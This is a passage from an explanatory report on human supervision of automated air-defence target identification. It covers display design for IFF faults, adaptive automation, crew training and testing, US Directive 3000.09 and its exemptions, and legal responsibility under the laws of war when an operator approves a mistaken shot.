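The benefit disappears if operators look at the machine's answer first or enter anything just to get past the question. Hawley and colleagues describe a similar problem with logs. Designers sometimes require operators to keep a log to stay alert, but operators can make entries without thinking about what they mean. In a less demanding version, operators would independently identify a random sample of tracks during quiet periods. This would also give commanders a record of how often the operators' identifications match the machine's.

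### Warning about a failing IFF or data link

The *Gettysburg*'s new watch did not know that the IFF equipment was failing, and an automatic warning could have alerted them. But Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* cites one account that the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. Operators may soon ignore a general warning that appears that often, especially if nobody acts on it. Air Force Times reports that Link 16 had suffered regular outages and that the strike group had left the IFF failures essentially unaddressed.

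Changing how the affected tracks appear would be more useful. "No reply" could mean that the equipment sent a query and received no answer, or that it was unable to send one. Only the first is evidence about the aircraft, and it may be weak. If the display uses the same symbol for both, the operator may mistake an equipment fault for an aircraft's failure to reply.

Engineers often want equipment to degrade gracefully, meaning it keeps working in a reduced form when a part fails. For example, a tracker can coast through a gap in the radar data. Hawley and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's objection that an automatic system can compensate for a growing fault so well that nobody notices until it is too late to correct. She argued that such systems should signal unambiguously that they are drifting towards failure. A tracker can keep following the target through the gap and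 still warn the operator by showing the track with a dashed outline.

Such a warning covers only faults that the equipment can detect, and a radar whose north alignment is wrong may still pass all its own tests. Crews therefore also need to enter the faults they discover themselves, and the display should keep showing those faults after a shift change.

### The same track on two displays

In this invented example, a drone approaches a site, and the operator has the 45 seconds calculated earlier. Friendly drones in the area carry equipment that answers IFF queries.

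| | First display | Second display |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Hostile, 92% | Hostile, 92%, calculated 20 seconds ago from course, speed and IFF |
| Position | Symbol on the map | Radar, 1 second ago |
| Image | Not shown | Camera, 40 seconds ago, shape unclear |
| IFF | Not shown | No reply; equipment now misses about half of friendly replies |

The second display shows that the 92% depends on faulty IFF equipment. If every object is either friendly or hostile and one in ten is hostile, the odds that an object is hostile start at 1 to 9. The drone's course and speed are twice as likely for a hostile object as for a friendly one. If the IFF equipment worked, silence would be 50 times as likely for a hostile object, and multiplying by both factors gives odds of 100 to 9, or 92%. With the fault, silence is only twice as likely for a hostile object, so the odds should be 4 to 9, or 31%.

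If the commander sets the same 90% firing threshold as in the previous section, only the first figure justifies a shot. An operator with the first display can approve or refuse, but has no particular reason to delay. The second display shows which evidence is missing and gives the operator a reason to hold fire briefly.

The crew has time to gather some more evidence. Reading the display might take 5 seconds, looking again with the camera 10, and radioing a neighbouring unit 20, which leaves 10 of the crew's 45 seconds to decide. Suppose the neighbouring unit's answers are right 19 times out of 20. If it says the drone is its own, the probability that the drone is hostile falls to about 2%. If it says the drone is not its own, the probability rises to 89%, and the crew would still need a little more evidence from the camera before firing.

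An operator facing six drones could not make a separate call about each one, but asking once which friendly drones are in the air might cover all six. Against the missile in the earlier example, the operator would have only 5 seconds, barely enough to read the display. The warning would be useful only if the crew had seen it before the attack and arranged for another unit to query unknown aircraft or for the airfield to announce returning ones.

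Without such a check, the better display only replaces one kind of error with another. Of 13 tracks with the same evidence, on average 4 are hostile and 9 are friendly. An operator who follows the first display fires at all 13, including the 9 friendly ones, while an operator who follows the second and cannot check further holds fire on all 13 and lets the 4 hostile ones through.

The software should also recalculate the figure it displays when it registers the fault. If it leaves 92% on the screen beside a warning, the operator has to work out the corrected figure during an attack, and may just choose a number somewhat below 92%.

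### Moving work to the machine when the crew is busy

**Adaptive automation** gives more tasks to the machine when the operator's workload is high and returns them when the workload falls. It is meant to help when fewer people have to handle more information, a problem that *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* (Arciszewski, de Greef and van Delft, 2009) describes. In the six-drone example, the system could take over the two clearest identifications.

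De Greef and Arciszewski propose to estimate workload from the number of tracks and how many are unknown, suspect or hostile. They also use two signs that the operator is falling behind: more disagreements between the operator's identifications and the machine's, and slower responses to the resulting alerts. The system would first take over the tasks that contribute least to the operator's understanding of the situation. A separate safety net would activate if an unidentified track came within a set distance. Such a safety net might have helped at Tower 22, where nobody assessed the unknown track.

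They tested part of this model with eighteen students, who identified ships and aircraft in scenarios with 9, 19 and 34 tracks. The students reported a higher workload in each larger scenario. The number of tracks with hostile behaviour also rose, from 1 to 7 to 16, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change added to the workload.

The main evidence that adaptive automation helps comes from *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* (de Greef, Arciszewski and Neerincx, 2010). Eight naval officers worked in a realistic simulated command environment. The paper reports an efficiency effect of 60% overall and 65% in the more complicated scenarios with irregular threats, with no negative side effects found.

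These are large gains, and experienced officers are better test subjects than students. But greater efficiency does not guarantee correct identification, and eight people are too few to rule out occasional harm. If adaptation caused serious trouble for one officer in ten, about 43% of eight-person groups would include no affected officer.

A system that treats disagreement as a sign of overload could also give more work to the software when the software is wrong. If a radar's north alignment is wrong, for example, the software may mislabel many aircraft, and a careful operator will often disagree with it. Measuring response times as well reduces this risk, since a careful operator may still answer alerts promptly, but investigating a real fault can slow responses too.

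Operators also have to know at all times which tasks are theirs. Van Tuijn and colleagues list confusion about the current mode as a disadvantage of their own flexible design. Such confusion contributed to the F-18 shootdown. A system that changes modes by itself gives operators more chances to be confused. Commanders can limit this confusion by deciding in advance which tasks the system may never take over.

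### What the system does if nobody responds

The default action matters most when the operator is too busy to respond. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes Weapon Safe, a feature the army later added to Patriot as a better solution than keeping launchers on standby. With Weapon Safe on, the system cannot engage a track unless an operator explicitly consents. The crew can therefore prepare to fire before deciding whether to do so. Weapon Safe would have removed the ambiguity behind the F-18 shootdown, but a crew that believed the false missile was real might still have consented.

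The names of some control modes don't make clear what the system does by default. Van Tuijn and colleagues propose a "human-approved" mode for safety-critical actions, and allow designers to lock certain actions to it. As they describe it, the system acts when a person approves or when a visible countdown ends, so it goes ahead if nobody responds. The countdown is useful because it shows the operator how much time remains, but a commander who wants the system to hold fire when nobody responds needs a different setting.

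Whether a system should fire when a countdown expires without an answer depends on how often it is right about the unanswered tracks. These are probably not typical, because operators answer quickly when the evidence is clear and take longer when it is doubtful. Suppose a system recommends 100 engagements, and 95 of the targets are hostile. The operator approves 80 clear ones in time, all hostile, and does not answer the other 20, of which only 15 (75%) are hostile. A commander who requires 90% accuracy should set the system to hold fire when the countdown expires, even though it is right 95% of the time overall.

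The consequences are different for incoming mortar bombs, and the commander may reasonably choose to fire. Hawley warns that operators who distrust the automation and insist on controlling it can become overwhelmed in an attack with many ballistic missiles. He also complains that Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which a person can influence an engagement. A default that holds fire for doubtful aircraft but not for clearly identified missiles would be one such point, if the software can reliably tell the two apart.

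### What training has to add

The Army Research Laboratory began studying the 2003 Patriot accidents in early 2004. According to Armed Forces Journal, its team's two main findings were that designers had automated every function they could and left operators to supervise the rest, and that crews had relied on the resulting system without questioning it enough. The team recommended giving operators more effective control and reconsidering how much expertise they needed.

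Hawley and colleagues write that operators need to know the facts and rules, judge what to do in a particular situation, and know which buttons carry out that decision. They observed that the army taught the facts, rules and buttons but neglected judgement. Trainees learned to respond to a given display with a given action, which works only when the display is correct.

To teach judgement, they recommend deliberate practice, in which trainees work through difficult cases and an instructor reviews their decisions. This requires realistic scenarios, good reviews and, above all, time. The laboratory's team later demonstrated such a course with soldiers from a working Patriot unit. Armed Forces Journal reports that the results were positive on every criterion but gives no figures, and the team was judging a course it had helped design. Units could get more of the training equipment afterwards,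 but the army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important.

Hawley credits the army with accepting after 2003 that Patriot can be wrong. Training began to include incidents similar to the accidents, and trainees learned how to question the system's classifications. But by 2017 the army had not substantially lengthened the training, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar mistakes continued in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. This suggests that crews had learned to recognise situations like the earlier accidents but were less able to cope with unfamiliar ones.

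Hawley's best-known conclusion from this experience is that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". In the earlier formula for wrong shots, such a crew stops none of the system's wrong recommendations, so its approval has no effect on the result. The claim is persuasive for crews that approve everything, but it is based on experience rather than measurement. A poorly trained crew may also refuse correct recommendations or respond too late, and the system then performs worse than it would by itself.

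A manufacturer's recent claim appears to contradict Hawley's argument. *Roke launches CORTEXA GUARDIAN counter-drone system* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the British company Roke designed its system for general soldiers who train for days rather than months, and that some users were operating it without supervision less than 48 hours after receiving it. Hawley cites research suggesting that operators of Patriot and similar systems need several years of full-time work to become competent.

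The two claims concern different tasks. Hawley writes about crews who manage an air battle and decide when to fire missiles. Salivio describes a system for detecting, tracking and identifying drones, and does not mention firing. In two days, soldiers can plausibly learn to set up such a system and read its screen. If they use it only to warn others to take cover, a mistake does little harm.

Both tasks involve identification, however, and a wrong label from a warning system can reach a gun crew through the network. According to Salivio, the Roke system does classification in the background and shows operators only the information they need for decisions. This makes it easy to learn, but an operator who never sees the underlying evidence may have no basis for doubting a label. Early customers deployed the system on their own, which Roke presents as evidence that it is easy to use, but this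 does not show that they would notice a mistake.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army and Navy have used similar automation in very different ways. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares the Army's Patriot with Aegis, the combat system on many Navy warships. Both systems can identify tracks automatically, recommend targets for a person to engage, or fire unless a person intervenes.

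| | Patriot in the Army | Aegis in the Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred practice | Automatic engagement as the default in 2002 guidance | Decisions by people, even with automatic functions available |
| Identification | Crews learned to trust the system's answer | Several qualified sailors take part and can work by hand |
| Training | Criticised for rote drills | Warns that equipment may fail |
| Main accident discussed | The 2003 shootdowns | The 1988 shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 |

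The comparison supports Hawley's argument in one respect, because requiring human approval did not prevent some of the mistaken engagements in 2003. In those incidents, according to Kahn and colleagues at CSET, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track.

It also shows that a preference for human decisions is not enough to prevent mistakes. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had received warnings of an attack. By the CSET account, Aegis correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. More data on the display would therefore not necessarily have saved the airliner.

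The CSET report appeared a month before the *Gettysburg* accident, which also happened on an Aegis ship. The accident weakens the idea that the Navy's practice is a dependable safeguard. Several sailors took part in identification, as the Navy intends, but they shared a false belief about the IFF equipment. The U.S. Navy also found a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that they did not challenge each other strongly enough.

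Sceptical operators can still shoot down a friendly aircraft if their instructions resolve every doubt in favour of firing. A 1991 Navy training manual, which CSET quotes as evidence of healthy scepticism, warns that IFF equipment may be malfunctioning and advises getting other aircraft to look at the contact. If time is short and no correct reply arrives, however, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Operators following that rule would treat the drone in the worked example as an enemy, although its probability of being hostile is 31%. It is unclear whether the *Gettysburg*'s crew had learned this rule.

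The accident does not show that the Army's approach was better, since accident records alone do not give comparable error rates. Practice and equipment also played a part. The ship and the carrier spent nearly 60% of their time under way apart, according to Air Force Times, and The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the Navy later spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. CSET's central argument, that organisations shape how crews use automation and that neither approach eliminates accidents, still holds.

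### How to test a crew

A crew that performs well when the automation is correct may never have shown that it can catch an error. Testers can check this by inserting false labels into a simulated exercise, so that some friendly aircraft appear as hostile and some attackers as friendly or unknown. A few attackers should produce no alert, to test whether the crew is still watching the parts of the display without alerts.

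Testers need to keep the kind of log described earlier and run comparable scenarios with the machine alone, the crew without the machine's labels, and the two together. If the two together do no better than the machine alone, the crew's approval is not improving the results, even if crew members believe it is.

A test needs enough false labels to show reliably whether a crew misses some of them. With only ten, a crew that misses one in ten on average would still catch them all about 35% of the time, and a crew that misses one in four would catch them all about 6% of the time. Testers can add more, but constant false labels may make a crew unusually suspicious, so some sessions should contain very few.

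Suppose testers compare two displays. In each exercise, the machine recommends 200 engagements, of which 40 are inserted errors.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| False labels refused, of 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Correct labels refused, of 160 | 2 | 24 |
| Wrong shots | 30 | 10 |
| Attackers not engaged | 2 | 24 |

If a wrong shot is nine times as bad as a missed attacker, the new display lowers the total harm in the exercise from the equivalent of 272 missed attackers to 114. But one in five recommendations in the exercise was false, far more than a good system should produce.

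If only 1% of recommendations are false in real use and crews behave as they did in the exercise, the old display becomes the better choice. For every 1,000 recommendations, it would lead to about 7.5 wrong shots and 12 missed attackers, for a weighted total of about 80. The new display would lead to 2.5 wrong shots and about 149 missed attackers, for a weighted total of 171. A tester would still choose the new display if they counted only the false recommendations that crews caught, or if they counted both kinds of error but didn't adjust for how rare false recommendations are.

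## What do military policy and international law require of the operator?

Test results like these help officials decide whether a weapon is ready for service. In the United States, the main rules for weapons that can choose their own targets are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. A limited search found no published update as of late November, so the 2023 version is the latest public text found, though a newer one may exist.

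### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that designers must build weapons that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...", but it does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the standard has no agreed definition, and American diplomats at the United Nations described it in 2016 as deliberately vague because the right level of judgement varies with the circumstances. That flexibility is reasonable in a rule that covers many kinds of weapon, but an operator can't learn from it whether a four-second look at a label is enough.

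The 2023 directive allows weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator, if they pass a senior review or qualify for an exemption. Officials sometimes describe the rule as stricter than this. In *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The think tank CSIS had already corrected the same misunderstanding about the 2012 version in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

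The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, though software may find, identify and rank those targets. A gun that can fire only with an operator's consent therefore probably counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, even if the operator's only information about the target is the software's label.

Other parts of the directive partly correct this. Displays must give operators "transparent feedback on system status", and the people concerned must be able to audit and understand the data sources. A display that used the same symbol for a silent aircraft and a broken IFF set would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

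These rules may not cover every step from finding a target to striking it, however. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems. The owner of a headquarters program that labels tracks and sends them to several guns could therefore argue that the program is not part of any weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends treating the entire sequence, known as the kill chain, as a weapon system in its own right. In air defence, a program that labels tracks at a distant headquarters would then fall under the same testing rules as the guns that rely on its labels.

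### The exemption for local defence

The directive normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. It exempts systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people in them against time-critical attacks or saturation attacks, in which many targets arrive at once. The exemption applies only if an operator supervises the system and its targets are equipment rather than people. A ship's automatic gun firing at incoming missiles is a clear example.

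| The exemption waives | It leaves in force |
|---|---|
| Senior approval before formal development | A written record of why the exemption applies |
| Senior approval before the system enters service | Realistic testing, including tests of later changes |
| The senior officials' check that the design and plan of use account for risks to non-targets | Legal review, operator training and a clear means of switching functions off |
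| | The requirement for human judgement, the law of war and the rules of engagement |

The exemption depends on how the military intends to use the system. A commander who wants to use an exempted gun for another purpose, such as attacking vehicles on a distant road, needs specific approval. But a gun that shoots down an airliner in error keeps its exemption, because nobody intended that use. The restriction to materiel also protects people less than it seems to, because an aircraft counts as materiel even when it has a crew.

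Supervision is the hardest condition to apply. Operators must be able to intervene and stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. In the earlier missile example, the operator had time to press a stop button, but had only 5 of the 10 seconds needed to check properly whether to press it. If a working button is enough, the system qualifies for the exemption. If supervision requires a realistic chance to recognise a mistake, the exemption is least justified in the fast attacks it was written for. The definition refers to what the system is "designed" to allow, which favours the reading that a working button is enough.

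A separate exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels also requires an operator to supervise, but the attack need not be time-critical or a saturation attack, even though nobody aboard would die while an operator decided whether to fire.

### Faster approvals in 2026

While the update is pending, the Pentagon has been speeding up approvals for counter-drone weapons. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum of 28 September that tells reviewers to treat delay as an operational risk. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* (St. Kitts Nevis Observer) adds that legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days, and that the services should not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new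 risk. The memorandum does not change the rules for operating the weapons. A corrected version of 5 November tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

Avoiding duplicate reviews is sensible if the circumstances are the same. A system that is safe at a remote desert base may not be safe beside a busy airport, so much depends on whether reviewers count the move as a material change. A reviewer who must justify every refusal also has a reason to approve doubtful cases.

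In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any update to the directive that shortened testing or reduced human judgement. He also asked how it would prevent friendly fire, according to his office. Congress may settle part of this by law. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report on a provision to keep people in charge of lethal force, but legislators were still negotiating the final bill in late November.

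### Britain and the Netherlands

British policy also sets no fixed level of human control. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on artificial intelligence calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. As noted above, Lord Astor's earlier statement that a person must authorise the release of a weapon could refer to each shot or only to switching on automatic mode, so it may not be stricter. On either reading, close-in defence fits the policy if someone supervises it.

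In 2016, the Dutch government adopted an advisory report that defines an autonomous weapon as one whose attack people cannot stop after launch. A Goalkeeper gun with a supervisor who can stop it seems to fall outside this definition. The American definition explicitly includes such systems, but American policy exempts many of them from review. Either way, the gun avoids the strictest controls, though the American approach at least requires officials to record why. The Dutch report also says that humans exercise control in a "wider loop" that includes setting the target criteria and deciding to deploy the weapon, which is close to the argument for earlier control in a previous section.

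### The law on a mistaken shot

The law of armed conflict requires **distinction**, which means forces may attack fighters and military objects but not civilians or civilian objects. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) counts acts of violence against an adversary as attacks "whether in offence or in defence", so defending a base does not exempt a crew from the rules on attacks.

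Article 57 of the Protocol requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but accepts that it must distinguish between military and civilian targets and take feasible precautions. For fighting at sea or in the air, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions", and lawyers debate how far its more detailed duties apply to a ship firing at an aircraft over open water. The customary duty to verify targets fills much of this gap.

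The Protocol requires forces to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Britain ratified it with a statement that this rule applies only if substantial doubt remains and does not override a commander's duty to protect troops. The old American naval instruction was to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply arrives, which comes close to reversing the presumption. That instruction would be especially hard to defend in airspace used by airliners, which cannot answer a military query.

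These rules protect civilians, not a force's own pilots. The Patriot crews that shot down the Tornado and the F-18 did not breach the rule of distinction, because both were military aircraft. Rules of engagement, military discipline and safety policies such as Directive 3000.09 have to prevent friendly fire.

Civil aircraft have additional protection under Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. States adopted the article in 1984, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. It requires every state to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, but preserves states' rights under the UN Charter, including self-defence. It states no exception for mistaken identity, although a state could argue that it fired at what it took to be a missile. Another article of the convention preserves the freedom of action of states affected by war,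 so the protection is clearest in peacetime.

Article 3 bis binds states rather than individual operators. In May 2025, the council of the UN's civil aviation agency upheld claims by Australia and the Netherlands that Russia had broken international air law in the 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. Russia denies responsibility. A similar claim over PS752 would concern the Iranian state's duties toward the aircraft, not only what one operator could see.

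### What is feasible in five seconds?

Britain's statement on the Protocol defines "feasible" as "practicable or practically possible" given all the circumstances at the time, including military ones. Under this definition, an operator with 5 seconds doesn't have to complete a 10-second camera check, but must still use what is available, such as a warning on the screen or a radio call already in progress. Britain also holds that only people with "the authority and practical possibility" to stop an attack have to cancel it. This excludes an operator who cannot recognise the mistake in time, or whose stop command cannot take effect before the shot.

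But what the operator has time to check depends partly on earlier choices. Suppose a nearby airport could send the crew a list of expected flights, and the operator could compare a track with it in 3 seconds. That would fit within the 5 seconds available, but the check is impossible without the list. If the commander could easily have obtained it, the operator's lack of time would be an odd reason to excuse the whole force.

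The wording of Article 57 supports this, since it covers those who *plan* an attack as well as those who decide on it. That would include the commander who chooses automatic mode and the planners who approve the firing zones. The operator shares the duty with them, because each must do what is feasible in their own position. An operator who learns that an airliner has strayed into the zone must try to stop the shot, however carefully others drew the zone.

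It is less clear whether planners can verify a target that has not yet appeared. They can establish that no civilian flights are expected and set criteria that only missiles should meet, but this verifies a category, and the article's phrase "the objectives to be attacked" suggests particular objects. A strict reader could conclude that a person must assess each one, though a more permissive reader could reply that the law requires feasible precautions without specifying when people must take them. The permissive reading is persuasive for a mortar bomb over a closed military range. It is much weaker for an unidentified aircraft near an airport, where new information is likely to arrive after the planners have finished.

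### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC seeks to ban those that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The restrictions it has proposed since 2021 include limits on the kinds of target, on where and how long a system operates, and on use where civilians are present. It also wants people to be able to supervise the system and intervene in time.

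A naval gun that fires only at missiles, over empty water and for a short period, could meet most of these conditions, though 5 seconds might not satisfy the last one. The same gun beside an airport probably could not, at least if its targeting criteria included aircraft. Because an aircraft is an object, the ban on targeting people would not necessarily cover firing at one, even with passengers aboard. The proposed limits on where and when to use the weapon therefore matter more for airliners than the ban does.

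States have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. The conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

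About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Decisions require consensus among the convention's 128 parties, so a few opponents were enough to block an agreement. Ukraine, which has urgent reasons to want better air defence, was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). A state can therefore support a treaty without opposing automatic defences.

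The outcome neither bans nor approves close-in defence. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) describes the weapons under discussion as those that can select and engage targets without human intervention in either step, which would include a gun in automatic mode. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that, according to the conference's Swiss chair, the new mandate would help determine which weapons to prohibit and which to allow under regulation. Close-in defence seems more likely to fall into the second group, because even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has accepted that some existing systems appear to be under meaningful control.

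### Should defensive systems have an exemption?

Supporters of an exemption can argue that it helps protect people under attack. Waiting for a signature or a button press may make the defence too late, and in many cases the target is a munition with nobody aboard. When a drone killed three soldiers at Tower 22, the base had no weapon that could shoot it down. Supporters can also note that the American exemption waives only two rounds of senior approval and still requires testing, training and legal review.

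One argument against the exemption is that a system can have a defensive purpose and still be dangerous. The Patriot crews, the *Gettysburg*'s crew and, by Iran's account, the operator who shot down PS752 all believed that they were defending something. In each case, that belief made the mistake more likely to end in a shot. The exemption also removes a senior-level outside check, in which an official can ask about risks that the system's buyers have overlooked. Human Rights Watch (2023) regards the whole directive as an inadequate response to the legal and accountability problems of autonomous weapons, so the remaining safeguards would be unlikely to satisfy it.

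An exemption is easiest to justify if it depends on how the system is set up. It could cover a gun that is set to engage only munitions, in a zone closed to civil traffic. A commander who widened the criteria to include aircraft, or moved the gun near an airport, would then need a new review. Such an exemption would exclude many defences against slow drones, because a drone can resemble a light aircraft. That exclusion would often be acceptable against a single slow drone, but much harder to accept during a mass attack.

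### Who answers for one mistaken approval?

Suppose that in wartime a small passenger plane diverts around a storm and flies low towards a military base. The software labels it a "hostile drone" and recommends firing. The operator sees the recommendation with 15 seconds left to decide and approves it after 4 seconds, and the weapon destroys the plane. Investigators later establish the following:

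| Person | What they could have done | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Looked at the camera picture, which showed a plane | 15 seconds, for a 10-second check |
| Commander | Passed on the airport's message about the diversion, and allowed for diversions when approving the firing zone | 6 minutes that day, and several weeks beforehand |
| Tester | Tried the software on civilian planes outside their usual corridors | Months |
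| Supplier | Warned crews clearly of a known tendency to mislabel low, slow planes, which it mentioned only in a technical annex | Years |

The operator could have completed the check, so approving without it was probably a failure to take a feasible precaution. This would not normally be a war crime, because the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, criminalises intentional attacks on civilians, and the operator believed the target was a drone. A charge of negligence or a disciplinary penalty is more likely. The operator would be less to blame if standing orders required crews to approve every hostile label unless they saw a reason to refuse. If the recommendation had appeared with only 5 seconds left, the operator would bear little blame, but the findings about the other three would be the same.

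The commander had more time and better information than the operator. The commander's failure to pass on the airport's message is a strong ground for finding that they also neglected a feasible precaution. Command responsibility covers a superior's failure to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, and the operator probably committed no crime, so prosecutors could not easily use it and would have to base their case on the commander's own conduct.

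The tester did not plan or decide upon the attack, so Article 57 is a poor basis for holding them responsible. In the United States, it would be more relevant to ask whether the tests met the directive's standard of realism. The directive also requires monitoring, so that changes in a system or its surroundings lead to further tests. There are signs that these duties can go unmet. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by Congress's audit office in which three of ten officials working on military AI projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the projects after deployment. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon division that promotes responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February.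 If the tester had asked for wider trials and superiors had refused, the superiors would bear much of the responsibility.

The supplier's share of responsibility depends on what it told the military. A clear warning would have shifted much of the responsibility to the officials who bought and used the system anyway. A sentence in an annex would protect the supplier less, especially if its sales material promised reliable identification. Even so, the passengers' families might have no claim against it. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives sued both the US government and companies that had helped build the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American appeals court dismissed the claims, reasoning that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people targeted with authorised force, even if they are targeted by mistake.

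The state would still have to answer to other states. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and requires it to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. The plane's home country would not have to prove which of the four people was most at fault.
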